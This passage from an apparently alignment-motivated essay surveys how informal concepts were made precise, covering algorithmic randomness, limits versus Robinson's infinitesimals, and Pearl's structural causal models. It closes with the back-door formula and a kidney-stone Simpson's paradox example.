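Most strings are nearly incompressible. There are at most 2^(n−10) − 1 binary programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each prints at most one string. So of the 2^n binary strings of length n, fewer than one in 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20. Kolmogorov proposed that the random strings are those whose complexity is close to their length.

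### Passing every test

Per Martin-Löf, who had visited Kolmogorov in Moscow, asked whether incompressible strings behave like coin tosses. Statisticians check for randomness with tests. One test might reject strings that contain far too many 1s. The statistician sets a level, such as 1/1,024, that limits the share of strings the test rejects. In *The Definition of Random Sequences* (1966), Martin-Löf defined a test in general as an algorithm that lists the strings it rejects at each of the levels 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

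Martin-Löf proved that a string fails algorithmic tests of randomness only to the extent that it is compressible. Suppose a test rejects a string of length n at the level 1/1,024. The test rejects at most 2^(n−10) strings of that length at that level, so someone who knows n and the test can identify the string by its place in a list of the rejected strings, which takes only n − 10 bits. Conversely, "reject any string that can be shortened by more than 10 bits" is a test at that level. So, up to a constant, Kolmogorov's random strings are exactly those that pass every test an algorithm can carry out.

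Martin-Löf used the same idea to define random infinite sequences. A test rejects a sequence on the basis of its opening digits, and the sequences it rejects at level m have a total probability of at most 2^(−m). A sequence fails the test if it is rejected at every level, and a sequence that fails no test is *Martin-Löf random*. Delahaye's example is a test for sequences in which every successive pair of digits is 01 or 10. At level m, the test rejects a sequence if its first m pairs all have this form. Of the 4^m ways to fill those pairs, 2^m qualify, so the probability is 2^(−m). The alternating sequence fails this test. Similar tests exclude Champernowne's sequence and every sequence that breaks the law of the iterated logarithm, including Ville's.

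Without the restriction to algorithms, every sequence would fail some test, because for any sequence there is a rule that, at level m, rejects exactly the sequences that share its first m digits. But there are only as many algorithms as whole numbers, so the sequences that fail some algorithmic test have a total probability of 0. Martin-Löf combined all these tests into a universal test. At level m, it rejects whatever the first test rejects at level m + 1, the second at level m + 2, and so on. The probabilities of these rejections add up to at most 2^(−m).

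He also defined the sequences that a fair or biased coin might produce, using tests that depend only on how the 1s are arranged, not on how many there are. He then proved that the proportion of 1s in every such sequence approaches a limit, which von Mises had to assume.

### How the three definitions meet

No infinite sequence satisfies the natural definition of randomness on which all of its opening segments must be incompressible, meaning that for some constant c the first n digits always have a complexity of at least n − c. The definition fails because a program in Kolmogorov's original sense does not mark its own end, so its length carries some information beyond what its digits contain. Every sequence has opening segments whose length happens to encode some of their own digits, and these segments are compressible.

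In the 1970s Leonid Levin and Chaitin solved the problem by requiring programs to be self-delimiting, so that no program is the beginning of another. Terwijn compares them to telephone numbers, since a caller would reach the wrong person halfway through dialling if one number were the beginning of another. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved in 1973 that, with this change, a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when its opening segments are all incompressible up to a constant.

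One half of the proof is short. The chance that a series of coin tosses begins with a given program of k bits is 2^(−k). Since no self-delimiting program begins another, the chances for all programs add up to at most 1. If a string can be shortened by more than m bits, the chance that a random sequence begins with it is less than 2^(−m) times the chance that the sequence begins with the string's shortest program. The chance that the sequence begins with any such string is therefore less than 2^(−m). A computer can list these strings by running all programs in parallel, so "some opening segment can be shortened by more than m bits" is a Martin-Löf test, and a sequence that passes it is incompressible up to a constant. For the other half, Schnorr showed how to give short codes to the strings that a test rejects.

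The third definition uses betting, and its main idea is Ville's. As Shafer and Vovk explain, Ville saw that a gambler who varies her stake might beat a collective even if no gambler who only chooses when to bet can. In his game a gambler divides her money between 0 and 1 before each digit, and whatever she put on the correct digit doubles. A sequence is random if no permitted strategy lets her winnings grow without limit. Here too the strategies must be restricted, because for any sequence there is one that always stakes everything on the digit that comes next. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) remarks that Church could have restricted Ville's strategies to the computable ones in 1940, but probably did not realize how important they were.

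Computable betting strategies alone do not define Martin-Löf randomness, because some sequences on which no computable strategy succeeds still fail a Martin-Löf test. Betting picks out the same sequences as statistical tests and compression once one also permits strategies whose value a computer can only approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the right figure without anyone knowing how close they are.

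### Two limits on complexity

No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity. If one did, a program of perhaps a hundred thousand bits could go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above one million, which no program shorter than a million bits can print. Finding a short program for a string therefore shows that it is not random, but there is no general way to show that a string is random. Chaitin proved that a given formal system of mathematics can establish the randomness of at most finitely many strings. In practice, people have to approximate the measure with ordinary file compressors, and Terwijn reports that this has sorted music by composer and languages by family without expert knowledge. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of machine intelligence uses Kolmogorov complexity as a weight, so it is also uncomputable.

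The other limit is the constant in the invariance theorem. One can design a universal machine that prints Terwijn's fifty tosses when its program is the single digit 0, and that handles any program beginning with 1 by dropping the 1 and running the rest as an ordinary machine would. On this machine the coin-toss record has a complexity of 1, and the alternating record is more complex. The theorem guarantees only that the complexities assigned by this machine and an ordinary one differ by at most a constant, which is too large to be informative for strings of fifty digits.

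*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) lists an attempt by Markus Müller to make precise the objection that the machine is unnatural. He tried to give each computer a probability that is lower the harder it is for other computers to imitate it, but found that no such probabilities exist for the set of all computers.

Martin-Löf randomness avoids the constant, but changing any finite number of digits does not affect whether a sequence is random, so a sequence that opens with a billion zeros can still be Martin-Löf random. The definitions that agree exactly therefore do not classify any finite record as random or nonrandom, including the two at the beginning of this section.

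### Schnorr's objection

Schnorr, who proved the theorem linking tests with compression, did not think Martin-Löf had found the right concept. He argued in 1971 that Martin-Löf's definition required random sequences to have properties "of no significance to statistics". He thought a sequence should count as non-random only if some effective process makes this evident.

In a Martin-Löf test, an algorithm keeps adding to a list of rejected strings, possibly forever. A statistician knows that the rejected sequences have a total probability of at most 2^(−m), but she may never be able to work out the exact value, so she cannot tell how much the test has still to reject. Schnorr admitted only tests for which one can compute this probability to any desired accuracy. The betting definition faces the corresponding criticism that nobody could place the bets, because the gambler may never learn how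 much to stake.

Schnorr's stricter standard excludes some tests, so more sequences count as random. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is also random against computable betting strategies, and every sequence random in this sense is also Schnorr random. Neither statement holds in reverse. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) describes how interest in these notions grew in the early 2000s.

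Martin-Löf's notion of randomness is also arguably too broad. Chaitin defined a number Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts when coin tosses supply its self-delimiting program, and proved that its binary digits are Martin-Löf random. Yet the first n digits are enough to solve the halting problem for every program of up to n bits. One runs all programs in parallel until the total probability of those that have halted reaches the value given by the n digits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running will never halt. A sequence that contains the answers to so many mathematical questions hardly seems patternless. If tests for randomness can use a list of which programs halt, Ω fails, and a smaller class of sequences passes.

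### Whether one definition is right

Delahaye defends what he calls Martin-Löf's thesis, that Martin-Löf randomness is the correct mathematical counterpart of the intuitive notion of randomness, just as Turing computability is for effective calculation. He gives most weight to the fact that definitions built on entirely different principles converge, and to the reasons for each definition. He also points out that the definition hardly changes when one varies its details, and that it excludes everything people had wanted to exclude.

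Delahaye concedes, however, that far fewer definitions converge for randomness than for computability, and that mathematicians had to withdraw earlier definitions that had also seemed natural, which never happened to Church's thesis. He finds Martin-Löf's thesis rather disappointing in practice. Schnorr wrote to him in 1989 that he did not believe in a simple natural concept of a random sequence, though he agreed that Martin-Löf's was "more basic and more simple" than his own. Delahaye concludes that Martin-Löf's definition is the best compromise available and expects later work to add to it without overturning it.

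Christopher Porter rejects both the thesis and its rivals. In *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), he argues that mathematicians should judge a definition of randomness by whether it captures a kind of typicality that appears in theorems about "almost every" point, rather than by whether it captures the intuitive conception. For example, a classical theorem implies that a curve that never falls has a definite slope at almost every point. Vasco Brattka, Joseph Miller and André Nies proved that the points at which every *computable* curve of this kind has a slope are exactly those that are random against computable betting strategies. If the theorem is extended to all computable curves whose total rise and fall is finite, the points are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones. Each theorem requires its own notion of randomness, and it would be odd to call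 one of them the true one.

Franklin (2021), in *A Church-Turing Thesis for Randomness?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She considers three desirable properties of random sequences and finds that Martin-Löf random sequences do not necessarily have them to a greater degree than other kinds do. She thinks consensus on such a thesis is unlikely.

I find Porter's position more convincing than Delahaye's, mainly because the convergence is less special than it looks.

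Schnorr's notion also has several equivalent definitions. It can be defined by his tests, by betting strategies whose winnings outgrow a bound computable in advance, or, as Rod Downey and Evan Griffiths showed in 2004, by incompressibility on a restricted kind of machine. Because tests, betting and compression agree at more than one level of strictness, their agreement cannot single out Martin-Löf's level. Porter (2021), in *The Equivalence of Definitions of Algorithmic Randomness*, denies that such equivalences are evidence that a definition captures the intuitive conception, and treats them as instances of one general scheme.

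Definitions can also converge on a wrong answer. Popper's condition and normality came from different ideas and turned out to be equivalent, yet both admit Champernowne's sequence. Delahaye himself warns that there are dozens of equivalent ways to define the primitive recursive functions, a class too small to include every computable function. Counterexamples exposed these mistakes. Nobody has given an analysis of randomness, comparable to Turing's analysis of a clerk computing by hand, that settles how strict the tests should be.

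Randomness lacks an analysis that would answer Kreisel's worry that equivalent definitions might share an error, so convergence is only weak evidence that Martin-Löf's definition is the right one. The same would hold for equivalent definitions of agency that lacked such an analysis.

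## Limits and infinitesimals: one practice made precise twice

MIRI's 2018 update cites Cauchy's overhaul of real analysis, the theory behind calculus, as one of its precedents. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz invented calculus in the late seventeenth century, and mathematicians used it very successfully for well over a century before anyone could say exactly what its basic concepts meant. Nineteenth-century mathematicians made the practice precise with limits. In 1961 Abraham Robinson made it precise again with infinitely small numbers, which most mathematicians had come to regard as incoherent.

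### An increment that is and is not zero

The derivative of a function measures how fast it changes. Leibniz's followers found the derivative of y = x² as follows.

1. Increase x by an infinitely small amount dx. Then y increases by dy = (x + dx)² − x² = 2x dx + dx².
2. Divide by dx, which gives dy/dx = 2x + dx.
3. Discard dx because it is infinitely small compared with 2x. The derivative is 2x.

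The philosopher George Berkeley attacked this reasoning in *The Analyst* (1734). The second step divides by dx, so dx cannot be zero. The third seems to require that dx is zero, since otherwise 2x + dx does not equal 2x. Berkeley held that anyone who rejects a supposition must also give up the results reached by using it. He was answering mathematicians who found religious doctrines unreasonable, and remarked that such an argument "would not be allowed of in Divinity".

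Berkeley wrote, "I have no controversy about your conclusions, but only about your logic and method." He thought the conclusions came out right because two errors cancelled. In terms of slopes, the line through two neighbouring points of the curve has slope 2x + dx. Treating this line as the tangent overstates the slope by dx, and discarding dx then corrects the error. But one can confirm that the errors are equal only by finding the tangent in some other way. For a similar curve, Berkeley relied on a theorem of the ancient geometer Apollonius.

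### Success without foundations

According to Grabiner's *Who Gave You the Epsilon?* (1983), no eighteenth-century mathematician gave Berkeley a fully adequate answer, and few spent much time trying. They were busy solving the equations for a vibrating string and the motion of the solar system, and rewriting all of mechanics in the language of calculus.

Grabiner's example of their style is Leonhard Euler's calculation of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …. Euler knew that if a polynomial's constant term is 1, the reciprocals of its roots add up to the coefficient of the linear term with its sign changed. He wrote (sin x)/x as an infinite series and put u for x², which gives 1 − u/6 + u²/120 − …. This series is zero when u is π², 4π², 9π² and so on. Treating it as a polynomial, he concluded that 1/π² + 1/(4π²) + 1/(9π²) + … = 1/6, so the original sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. Nobody had shown that the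 rule for polynomials also holds for infinite series, but anyone could check the answer by adding up enough terms.

Grabiner explains that such methods seldom led to mistakes because mathematicians mostly worked with power series and functions from physical problems, where errors are rare, and because the best of them had a deep sense of which methods to trust. Their interest in foundations grew towards 1800 for reasons that had little to do with errors. Joseph-Louis Lagrange and others felt that the old methods were nearly exhausted, and in 1784 he and his colleagues at the Berlin Academy offered a prize for a sound foundation. Mathematicians also increasingly earned their living by teaching, which forced them to explain the basic concepts. Cauchy's foundations come from his lectures at the École Polytechnique in Paris.

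### Epsilon and delta

In 1817 Bernard Bolzano defined a continuous function in essentially the modern way, but few people knew his work until the 1860s. Cauchy's textbook *Cours d'analyse* (1821) had far more influence. It defines a limit in words, as a fixed value that a variable approaches until the difference is as small as we wish. Newton had written something similar. Grabiner thinks Cauchy's advance was to translate the words into inequalities whenever he needed them in a proof. Eighteenth-century mathematicians already used inequalities to estimate errors. They took a given number of terms of a series and worked out how far the total could be from the true value. Cauchy started from the permitted error and asked how many terms would be enough to stay within it.

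Karl Weierstrass gave the definition the form that students now learn. A quantity q(h) has the limit L as h approaches 0 if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that |q(h) − L| < ε whenever 0 < |h| < δ. The tolerance ε can be any positive number, and keeping a nonzero h within δ of 0 is enough to meet it. The derivative of a function f at x is the limit of (f(x + h) − f(x))/h as h approaches 0.

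If f(x) = x², the quotient equals 2x + h for every h other than 0. It differs from 2x by |h|, so δ = ε always works. For example, at x = 3 with ε = 0.01, any nonzero h between −0.01 and 0.01 gives a quotient between 5.99 and 6.01. The increment h is never zero and is never discarded. The derivative 2x is the number that the quotients approach, and it need not equal any of them. Berkeley's objection therefore no longer applies, and the definition replaces the notion of an infinitely small quantity with a rule about ordinary numbers.

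### What imprecision cost

Cauchy's book also contains a theorem that, as modern readers understand it, is false. It states that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a definite total at every point, then the total is also a continuous function. In 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel pointed out that the theorem "suffers exceptions". His example was

sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − …

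Every term is a smooth wave. The sum is x/2 for every x between −π and π, so it climbs towards π/2, about 1.57, as x approaches π, then suddenly drops to 0 at π.

Replacing x with π − x turns Abel's series into sin x + (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 + …, which moves the jump to 0 and makes the trouble easier to see. The total is now (π − x)/2 for x between 0 and 2π. At x = 1 the first ten terms add up to 1.12, close to the total of 1.07. At x = 0.01 they add up to 0.10, while the total is 1.57. The series converges at every point, but it needs more and more terms to get near its total as x gets closer to 0.

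*Uniform convergence* excludes this behaviour. A series converges at every point if, for every x and every ε, there is a number N such that the sum stays within ε of the total once it includes N terms. Here N may depend on x. The series converges uniformly if, for every ε, one N works for all x.

Cauchy's theorem is true if the convergence is uniform. To establish that the total is continuous at x, the proof must show that it hardly changes when x moves to a nearby point x + h. The sum of the first N terms hardly changes, because it is a finite sum of continuous functions. The proof also needs a single N for which the sum of the remaining terms is negligible at x and at every nearby point. Ordinary convergence provides a suitable N for each point separately, but perhaps no single N for all of them.

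Cauchy returned to the theorem in 1853, adding that the sum of the later terms must "always" become infinitely small. He also discussed the series with the jump at 0 and found that, at x = 1/n, the terms from the nth onwards add up to about 0.62 however large n is. Many historians take his "always" to mean uniform convergence, though he did not explain the word. *Where did the examples of Abel's continuity theorem go?* (2020) credits Weierstrass with the concept that corrected the theorem.

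Grabiner points out that phrases such as "for all" did not distinguish "for any epsilon and for all x" from "for any x, given any epsilon". In Weierstrass's notation, a writer must choose an order. The mistake also arose outside the power series that had been safe for Euler's generation, since Abel's series is a sum of waves. Wentworth worries that in alignment, too, an informal concept may work well in familiar cases and fail in new ones.

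### Robinson's hyperreal numbers

Once mathematicians could do calculus with limits, many dismissed infinitesimals. Kanovei, Katz and colleagues (2026) collect examples in *A philosophical history of infinitesimals*. Cantor compared infinitesimals to the cholera bacillus, and Russell called them "unnecessary, erroneous, and self-contradictory". In 1928 Carnap, who later introduced explication, in 1945, called the infinitesimal a pseudo-concept. Felix Klein was less dismissive. He said that a serious theory of infinitesimals would have to prove the mean value theorem, which says that at some point a smooth curve has a slope equal to its average slope. He did not think this was impossible, but said nobody had done it.

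Robinson presented his solution in 1961 and called it *nonstandard analysis*. He extended the real numbers to the *hyperreal numbers*, which include infinitely small and infinitely large numbers. One way to construct them is to let every infinite sequence of real numbers represent a hyperreal number, and to add and multiply sequences term by term. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … represents 5. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents a positive infinitesimal, because its terms eventually fall below any positive real number. Its reciprocal, 1, 2, 3, …, is infinite.

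Sequences such as 0, 1, 0, 1, … need a further rule. An *ultrafilter* is a consistent choice of which sets of positions count as "almost all", and two sequences represent the same number if they agree at almost all positions. The alternating sequence then equals either 0 or 1, depending on the ultrafilter.

The hyperreals are useful partly because of the *transfer principle*. By this principle, a statement about real numbers is true exactly when the corresponding statement about hyperreals is true, provided that "for every" and "there is" range only over numbers. For instance, every nonzero real number has a reciprocal, so every nonzero infinitesimal has one too. Leibniz had relied on a similar rule, that "the rules of the finite are found to succeed in the infinite".

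The restriction to numbers matters because every bounded, nonempty set of real numbers has a least upper bound, but the set of infinitesimals does not. If its least upper bound b were infinitesimal, 2b would be a larger infinitesimal. If b were not infinitesimal, b/2 would be a smaller upper bound.

By the second principle, every finite hyperreal number is infinitely close to exactly one real number, its *standard part*. The derivative of f at a real number x is the standard part of (f(x + dx) − f(x))/dx, if this is the same real number for every nonzero infinitesimal dx. For x² the quotient is 2x + dx, and its standard part is 2x. Leibniz's followers used the same steps, except that the last one now rounds the quotient to the nearest real number. Since dx is never zero, Berkeley's charge of inconsistency fails here as well.

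Robinson's definition and Weierstrass's give the same derivatives, and transfer provides a short proof. Suppose L is the derivative by Weierstrass's definition. Then for any real ε > 0 there is a real δ > 0 such that the difference quotient is within ε of L for every nonzero real h with |h| < δ. By transfer, the same holds for every nonzero hyperreal h with |h| < δ. A nonzero infinitesimal h is smaller in absolute value than every such δ, so its quotient differs from L by less than every positive real ε, and the quotient's standard part is therefore L.

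Conversely, suppose that the quotient is infinitely close to L for every nonzero infinitesimal h. Then for any real ε > 0, every positive infinitesimal δ satisfies the ε-δ condition, so by transfer some positive real δ does too.

### Evidence of fruitfulness

The best-known early success of nonstandard analysis concerns linear operators, which transform the points of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling. An *invariant subspace* is a smaller space that the operator maps into itself, as a rotation maps its axis into itself. Every operator on a complex space of finite dimension greater than one has an invariant subspace. The question is much harder for Hilbert spaces, which may have infinitely many dimensions. Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith had proved that an invariant subspace exists if the operator is *compact*, roughly meaning that operators of finite rank can approximate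 it as closely as one likes.

Allen Bernstein and Robinson went further by proving, as *A new method for constructing invariant subspaces* states, that an operator T has an invariant subspace if some polynomial in T, such as T² + 3T, is compact. They placed the Hilbert space inside a space whose dimension is an infinite hyperreal whole number. By transfer, they could treat this larger space as if its dimension were finite.

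Paul Halmos and Smith had raised the question. According to a letter cited in *A non-standard analysis of a cultural icon* (2016), Halmos had the manuscript by June 1964. He translated the proof into ordinary mathematics almost line by line, and the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics* published both versions in the same 1966 issue. *Infinite-Dimensional Linear Algebra and Solvability of Partial Differential Equations* (2021) complains that the translation deflected attention from the most spectacular early application of Robinson's theory. Halmos thought nonstandard analysis was too specialized a tool. Almost a decade later, Victor Lomonosov proved a more general theorem without it.

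Halmos showed that the theorem could be proved without infinitesimals, but he did so by translating a proof that used them. The logician Martin Davis, who had tried to rehabilitate Leibniz's infinitesimals as an undergraduate, regarded the theorem as the best evidence that the new method was fruitful, according to the survey *Martin Davis* (2025).

Logicians have since proved that anyone can, in principle, do what Halmos did. A theory is a *conservative extension* of a smaller one if every statement in the smaller theory's language that can be proved in the larger theory can already be proved in the smaller. Hrbacek and Katz (2020), in *Infinitesimal analysis without the Axiom of Choice*, proved that a theory called SPOT is a conservative extension of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. SPOT adds the word "standard" and three axioms, which assert transfer, the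 existence of a whole number that differs from every standard one, and the existence of standard parts.

The result answers Russell's charge that infinitesimals are contradictory, because a contradiction in SPOT would imply one in ordinary set theory, which has no infinitesimals. It also answers the complaint that infinitesimals depend on ultrafilters, whose existence one cannot prove without some form of the axiom of choice. SPOT does not use this axiom, which permits infinitely many arbitrary choices at once.

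But conservativity also means that SPOT cannot prove any theorem about ordinary numbers that ordinary set theory cannot. The case for infinitesimals therefore has to be that they make some proofs easier to find, which Dutilh Novaes and Reck count as fruitfulness. Bernstein and Robinson's theorem supports that case, but it is limited evidence because it is only one theorem and others soon proved it without infinitesimals.

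The two theories also compete as ways of teaching calculus. Jerome Keisler wrote a first-year textbook based on the hyperreals, in which dy/dx is a quotient. Kanovei and colleagues note that teachers of conventional courses often warn students not to think of it as one, although the formulas behave as if it were. The argument for Keisler's approach is plausible, but most courses still teach limits.

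### What Cauchy meant

Since both theories grew out of the same practice, historians have argued about which one Cauchy was closer to. Grabiner credits him with the first delta-epsilon proofs. In 1823 he chose two small numbers, δ and ε, so that the difference quotient stayed between f′(x) − ε and f′(x) + ε whenever h was smaller than δ. But he also called a function continuous if an infinitely small change in the variable always produces an infinitely small change in the function's value.

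*A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (Katz 2021) describes two schools. One holds that Cauchy's infinitesimals were just variables that approach zero, and that he mentioned them because the École Polytechnique required it. The other, to which Katz and the historian Detlef Laugwitz belong, holds that Cauchy reasoned with genuine infinitesimals. Its members note that he kept using them in research long after he stopped teaching there. They also stress the 1853 paper, where he called n infinite, so that x = 1/n is infinitely close to 0. But he once wrote of "an infinitely small quantity, that is a variable whose numerical value decreases indefinitely", and Katz's school has to treat this as shorthand.

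The dispute is bitter. The historian Gert Schubring has accused Katz and his co-authors of a "crusade" against the historiography of mathematics, and they have accused him of sloppy writing. Richard Arthur and David Rabouin argued in 2024 that nonstandard analysis is no guide to Leibniz's infinitesimals either. Kanovei and colleagues reply that they are comparing procedures rather than foundations. *Who Gave you the Cauchy-Weierstrass Tale?* (2011) also denies that Cauchy's approach was a variant of Robinson's.

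The 1853 calculation is the best evidence for Katz's school, but it does not settle the question. One can also read x = 1/n as a sequence of ordinary points, and the calculation then shows that the convergence is not uniform in Weierstrass's sense. Both modern theories can reproduce Cauchy's argument, so a fit with one does not show that he had it in mind. His usage was probably not definite enough to favour either.

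### Two explicata of one practice

Limits and infinitesimals are both good explicata by Carnap's criteria. They are equally exact and give the same derivatives. Robinson's infinitesimals are more similar to what Leibniz wrote, while Weierstrass's limits are simpler because they need no new numbers. A mathematician can choose between them according to her purpose. The same might be true of two definitions of agency, but mathematicians could check both accounts of calculus against many answers they already knew to be right, and researchers have no comparable stock of settled cases of agency.

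Infinitesimals also show that a concept may be recoverable after able people have dismissed it as incoherent. Berkeley and Russell found a real defect in how people reasoned about infinitesimals, but they were wrong that no consistent theory could support the practice. A similar verdict on the concept of a goal would therefore not be final. Still, the success of calculus gave people reason to suspect that something sound lay behind infinitesimals, and there is less reason for hope when an incoherent concept has no such record.

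## Causation: Pearl's structural models and the do-operator

In 1912 Russell, who had called infinitesimals self-contradictory, argued that advanced sciences such as physics do not use the notion of cause and that philosophers should give it up. Doctors and economists can hardly follow this advice, because they need to know what will happen if someone takes a drug or a government raises a tax. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave such questions an exact form. Philosophers had long tried to define causation in terms of something simpler, but Pearl started from the idea of intervening in a system and worked out how the results of interventions relate to what people can observe without intervening.

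### Why regularity and probability are not enough

On a view that goes back to David Hume, striking a match causes it to light because matches struck in such conditions always light. This view wrongly implies that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, since many smokers never develop it. It also wrongly implies that a falling barometer causes storms, since storms regularly follow.

Hans Reichenbach (in 1956) and Patrick Suppes (in 1970) analysed causation in terms of probability. The central idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, is that causes change the probabilities of their effects. Smoking can then cause cancer without always doing so, but the barometer is still a problem. Suppose the air pressure is low on 20 per cent of days. On those days a barometer falls with probability 0.9 and a storm comes with probability 0.6, independently of each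 other. On other days the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05. A storm then comes on 43 per cent of days when the barometer falls and on about 6 per cent of days when it does not.

Reichenbach's solution was to look for a common cause. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's common cause principle* (2010), two geysers a mile apart erupt at irregular intervals but almost always together, so one suspects they share a source. Once we know the state of the common cause, its effects should be independent. On low-pressure days, for instance, the chance of a storm is 60 per cent whether or not the barometer falls. Reichenbach said the pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm, and Suppes did not count an event as a genuine cause if something earlier screens it off. Sober points out that without the common cause principle, a probabilistic theory can wrongly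 classify a mere correlate as a cause. But the principle does not seem to hold universally.

The remaining difficulty is to say which factors to hold fixed. If we compare smokers and non-smokers who have equal amounts of tar in their lungs, much of the effect of smoking disappears, because tar is one of the ways in which smoking causes cancer. Holding fixed only earlier events does not solve the problem. Suppose someone tosses two coins and rings a bell unless both land tails. Later, a patient takes a useless drug if the first coin landed heads, and recovers if the second did. Holding the bell fixed makes the drug look harmful, because among the cases in which the bell rang, half of those who took the drug recovered, while everyone who did not take it recovered.

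In 1979 the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that the comparison must hold fixed the other *causes* of the effect. That seems right, but it uses the notion that the theory was supposed to define. A cleverer formula would not help, because probabilities alone cannot determine what an intervention would do. Suppose that smoking causes tar and tar causes cancer. Exactly the same probabilities could arise if cancer caused tar and tar caused smoking, or if tar caused both smoking and cancer. Yet persuading people to stop smoking would reduce cancer only in the first case.

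### Pearl's predecessors

The geneticist Sewall Wright already drew causes as arrows in 1921. He gave each arrow in his path diagrams a number for its strength, and calculated correlations by multiplying the numbers along each path and adding the products. Suppose that W affects X with strength 0.5 and Y with strength 0.4, and that X affects Y with strength 0.3. If the variables are standardized, the correlation between X and Y is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.5, of which only 0.3 comes from the effect of X. The method assumed linear relationships, and the investigator had to supply the diagram.

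Statisticians developed another approach from randomized experiments. Jerzy Neyman in the 1920s, and Donald Rubin from the 1970s, described each patient by two *potential outcomes*, Y(1) if she takes the drug and Y(0) if she does not. The effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because she either takes the drug or doesn't. But if a coin toss decides who takes it, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average effect.

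In *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines asked how much of a causal diagram one can recover from data. If two variables are independent but become dependent when one holds a third fixed, as with the coins and the bell, the third is probably a common effect. Their algorithms use such patterns to narrow down the possible diagrams, though not always to one. They assume that separate influences do not cancel exactly.

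### Replacing an equation

A *structural causal model* consists of variables, an equation for each variable, and a probability distribution for the factors that the model leaves unexplained. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) writes the equation for a variable V as V = f(Pa(V), ε), where Pa(V) stands for V's direct causes, called its *parents*, and ε for the unexplained factors, treated as random noise. One can draw the model as a graph with an arrow from each parent to each of its children. Pearl's main results concern graphs without loops, in which no variable causes itself, even indirectly.

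For the weather example, let L be low pressure, B a falling barometer and S a storm. L is the parent of both B and S. The equals sign in a structural equation expresses an assignment, so the equation cannot be rearranged as in algebra. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern gives the example X = U + Y in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). If Y is 3 and U is 2, X becomes 5, but it doesn't follow that setting X to another number would change Y.

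Pearl's *do-operator* represents an intervention. To find the effect of do(X = x), one replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes all arrows into X. If someone pushes the barometer's needle down, the needle no longer depends on the pressure, but the equations for pressure and storms still apply. P(S | do(B)) is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16 per cent, the same as the overall probability of a storm, whereas P(S | B) is 43 per cent.

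If the noise terms are independent, the probability of any combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given its parents, which in the weather example is P(l) P(b | l) P(s | l). An intervention on B deletes the factor P(b | l) and keeps the rest. The value Y takes after do(X = x) is what Rubin would call the potential outcome Y(x), so every structural model determines a set of potential outcomes.

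### The back-door formula

Often nobody can carry out the intervention, and researchers have only records of what people chose to do. Pearl's *back-door criterion* gives conditions under which such records are enough. Suppose that Z is a set of measured variables that X does not affect, and that Z blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

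A path is any chain of arrows, whatever their directions. Z blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path where two arrowheads do not meet, such as a common cause. Z also blocks a path if two arrowheads meet at some variable on it and Z contains neither that variable nor any of its effects. Holding the bell fixed was a mistake because the path through it was already blocked.

The ordinary conditional probability is P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x). The back-door formula differs only in weighting each value of Z by how common it is among everyone, rather than among people who got treatment x.

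Charig and colleagues published a real example in 1986, comparing kidney stone treatments at a group of London hospitals between 1972 and 1985. The online note *Confounding* gives the figures for 350 patients who had open surgery (treatment A) and 350 who had a form of keyhole surgery (treatment B). Here are the success rates, with the back-door estimates in the last column.

| Treatment | Small stones | Large stones | All patients | Adjusted for size |
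|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open surgery | 93% (81 of 87) | 73% (192 of 263) | 78% (273 of 350) | 83% |
| B, keyhole surgery | 87% (234 of 270) | 69% (55 of 80) | 83% (289 of 350) | 78% |

Treatment B did better overall, but A did better for both small and large stones. Doctors preferred to save A, which was open surgery, for difficult cases, so 75 per cent of A's patients had large stones, compared with 23 per cent of B's. To adjust for this, we weight the success rate for each stone size by its share of all 700 patients, of whom 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones. This gives 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730, or about 83 per cent, for A and 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688, or about 78 per cent, for B. By coincidence, these are nearly the raw rates swapped.

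Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) traces the observation back to Karl Pearson in 1899. The arithmetic is consistent, but a doctor cannot tell from the numbers alone which column to act on. Suppose that the same table had recorded high or low blood pressure *after* the operation instead of stone size, and that the operations worked partly by changing blood pressure. Adjusting for blood pressure would then remove part of the effect, so the doctor should use the column for all patients and choose the other treatment, as long as nothing else affected both the choice of treatment and its success.

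The adjusted rates are correct only if nothing besides stone size influenced both the doctors' choice and the result. *Confounding* mentions the availability of an experienced surgeon as another possible influence, which might reverse the conclusion again. Only a randomized trial could rule out all such influences.

### What the completeness proofs guarantee

Sometimes nobody has measured the common cause. In Pearl's example, a gene may cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar, and the gene does not affect tar directly, one can still calculate the effect of smoking on cancer.

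1. Nothing confounds smoking (x) and tar (z), so P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x).
2. The gene can confound tar and cancer (y) only through smoking, so adjusting for smoking is enough, and P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′).
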